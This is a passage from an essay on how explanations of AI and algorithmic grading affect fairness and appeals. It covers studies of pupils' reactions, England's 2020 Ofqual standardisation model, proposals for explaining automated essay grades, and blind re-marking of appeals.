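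More recent research suggests that students' reactions also depend on who gives the reason. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, Fan and Qi, 2026), 250 Chinese pupils with an average age of 13 imagined getting 6 out of 10 for maths homework. Some read that they had lost four points for skipping steps, and others read no reason. Pupils who read the reason rated the teacher's grading at 4.0 out of 5 for fairness, compared with 3.2 among those who didn't. For the AI's grading, the ratings were 3.1 and 2.9.

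The same reason therefore seemed to help the teacher much more than the AI. But Zhang and colleagues assigned one whole class to each of the four versions. If one class happened to like its maths teacher more, that alone could have produced the wider gap.

Explanations may help students more when the purpose is learning. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* cites a study by Barria-Pineda and colleagues in which explanations made students engage more with recommended material and succeed more often. A student who doubts a recommended exercise can also try it and see whether it helps, which she can't do with a grade.

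*Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource* (Chen, 2026) reports early results from 72 undergraduates learning the programming language R. One group had no AI, another could ask an AI that gave only answers, and a third could ask one that also explained its reasoning step by step. For example, a student might ask why R won't calculate the average of her numbers. The answer-only AI would give her a corrected line of code. The other would also explain that one value is missing, that this makes the average come out as missing too, and how the correction tells R to ignore the missing value.

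After three half-hour sessions, students who had seen the steps understood the material significantly better than the other two groups. They didn't engage significantly more than students who had seen only answers. The study is small, and R may suit step-by-step explanations unusually well.

A student can check these steps by running the code, but a good lesson about R wouldn't explain why an AI had given her assignment a failing grade.

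### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to choose applicants. Schools instead sent exam boards a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students within each grade.

Teachers' grades were generous overall. They would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a summary by England's exam regulator, Ofqual. Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students with strict teachers. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to standardise the grades.

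The model predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in a subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted them if that year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students. The teachers' ranking then determined who got which grade. Teachers' grades counted for more in small groups, for which no statistical model was reliable.

In a simplified example, 20 students take A-level history at a school where, in past years, 10% got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. If this year's students have similar earlier results, the model allows two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked third gets a B, even though the teacher believes that four students deserve an A.

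A lack of openness was not the main problem. Ofqual considered how easy the model would be to explain to schools when it chose it, and it published the method on 13 August 2020. FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020) lists the full report at 319 pages. Our third-ranked student could have learned how the system worked in far more detail than most people ever can.

She would also have found two true counterfactuals. She would have got an A if her teacher had ranked her second, or if earlier students at her school had done better. She could argue for the higher rank only by arguing that a classmate should have a lower one, and she had no control over the earlier students' results. Her essays and mock exams counted only through her teacher's judgement, so she couldn't use them to contest the calculation. Ofqual's summary pointed students who wanted a better grade to exams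 in the autumn.

In a leaflet on the method, Ofqual explained that the model would ignore whether a school's results had been rising or falling, because few schools showed a steady trend and any prediction from one would be unreliable. That is a reasonable choice for a national average, but it also gave students at the few schools that had improved a clear explanation of why their grades might be too low.

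Ofqual also published the model's accuracy. In tests on the previous year's results, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with very few entries. But this is little comfort to a student who needs an A for her university place and gets a B, even if the B is probably within one grade of the correct grade.

Individual appeals did not resolve the dispute. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, a later official study, acknowledges that standardisation "did not command public confidence". The policy changed in August 2020, and Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

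Our student would then have got her A. But a student with a stricter teacher would have gained less or nothing, so the change brought back some of the unfairness between schools that the model was meant to remove.

### What an appeal needs

A student who disputes an AI's grade for her essay has work that someone can mark again, unlike the students of 2020, who had no exam papers to re-mark. This gives her a much better chance than they had if the university tells her what the grade was based on.

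*XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* (Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, 2026) describes what explanations of automated grading might look like for students, teachers and administrators. Its proposals come from legal and technical analysis, not an experiment, and the figures in its examples are invented.

In their example for students, an essay gets 85 out of 100. The explanation praises its argument, which earned 35 of 40 points, and criticises its evidence, which earned 10 of 20. It recommends more examples and citations, especially in two named paragraphs. This feedback is useful but accounts for only 45 of the 85 points. The student must have earned full marks on the other 40 points, but she isn't told what they were for. The explanation also doesn't help her show that her evidence deserved more than 10.

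The examples for staff contain better grounds for an appeal. The teacher learns that writing style accounts for 47% of the variation in the class's grades, although the marking scheme gives it a weight of 30%. The administrator learns that the system agrees with human markers on 91% of essays overall but on only 74% in philosophy. A philosophy student who knew this would have a good reason to ask for a second opinion, but the student's version leaves it out.

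The 47% needs care, because it doesn't prove that the system weighs style too heavily. Suppose the system follows the marking scheme exactly, with weights of 40% for argument, 30% for evidence and 30% for style. If students' style scores vary one and a half times as much as their other scores, and the three scores are unrelated, style will account for

$$\frac{(0.3 \times 1.5)^2}{0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + (0.3 \times 1.5)^2} \approx 45\%$$

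of the variation in grades. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck sensibly treat the figure as a reason to review borderline grades.

They also warn that LIME's variation between runs could cause problems when a student challenges a grade. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), educators trusted AI models less as the models' explanations for a student diverged, but didn't lose trust in human teaching assistants who gave the same conflicting reasons. A university can avoid giving a student conflicting explanations by saving the original one with the grade. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck recommend keeping records that link each decision to the model version, data and features behind it.

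Together with the kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues say can overturn a decision, these proposals suggest what a student should receive:

| Information | What she could use it to show |
|---|---|
| Points for every criterion, adding up to the grade | A mark doesn't fit the published marking scheme |
| The exact file and data that the system processed | The system read an old draft or missed a page |
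| The saved explanation and model version | The university has since changed its reasons |
| How often the system agrees with human markers in her subject | Her grade deserves a second look |
| How to submit new evidence, and who can change the grade | The system lacked a relevant fact, such as an agreed extension |

A student with a good case could still lose it if the reviewer starts from the AI's mark, as the Greek teachers did. The reviewer should mark the essay without seeing the AI's grade or explanation. Unlike a tutor who decides first and then sees the AI's advice, the reviewer never gets the chance to switch to the AI's answer. Someone else can compare the two marks afterwards.

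Blind marking also makes the appeal depend less on a faithful explanation. The reviewer can judge how many points the evidence deserves without knowing why the system gave it 10.

The extra marking would be manageable if few students appealed. In the administrator's example, the system graded 4,847 essays in a semester. If 5% of students appealed and each essay took 20 minutes to mark, the university would need about 81 hours. But students who don't know how to appeal, or are afraid to, wouldn't benefit.

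The university could reach some of them by blind-marking a random sample of essays in every subject, with larger samples where agreement is low. The 74% agreement in philosophy is enough reason to check the grades there before any student complains, though it doesn't mean that a quarter of them are wrong, because human markers disagree with each other too.
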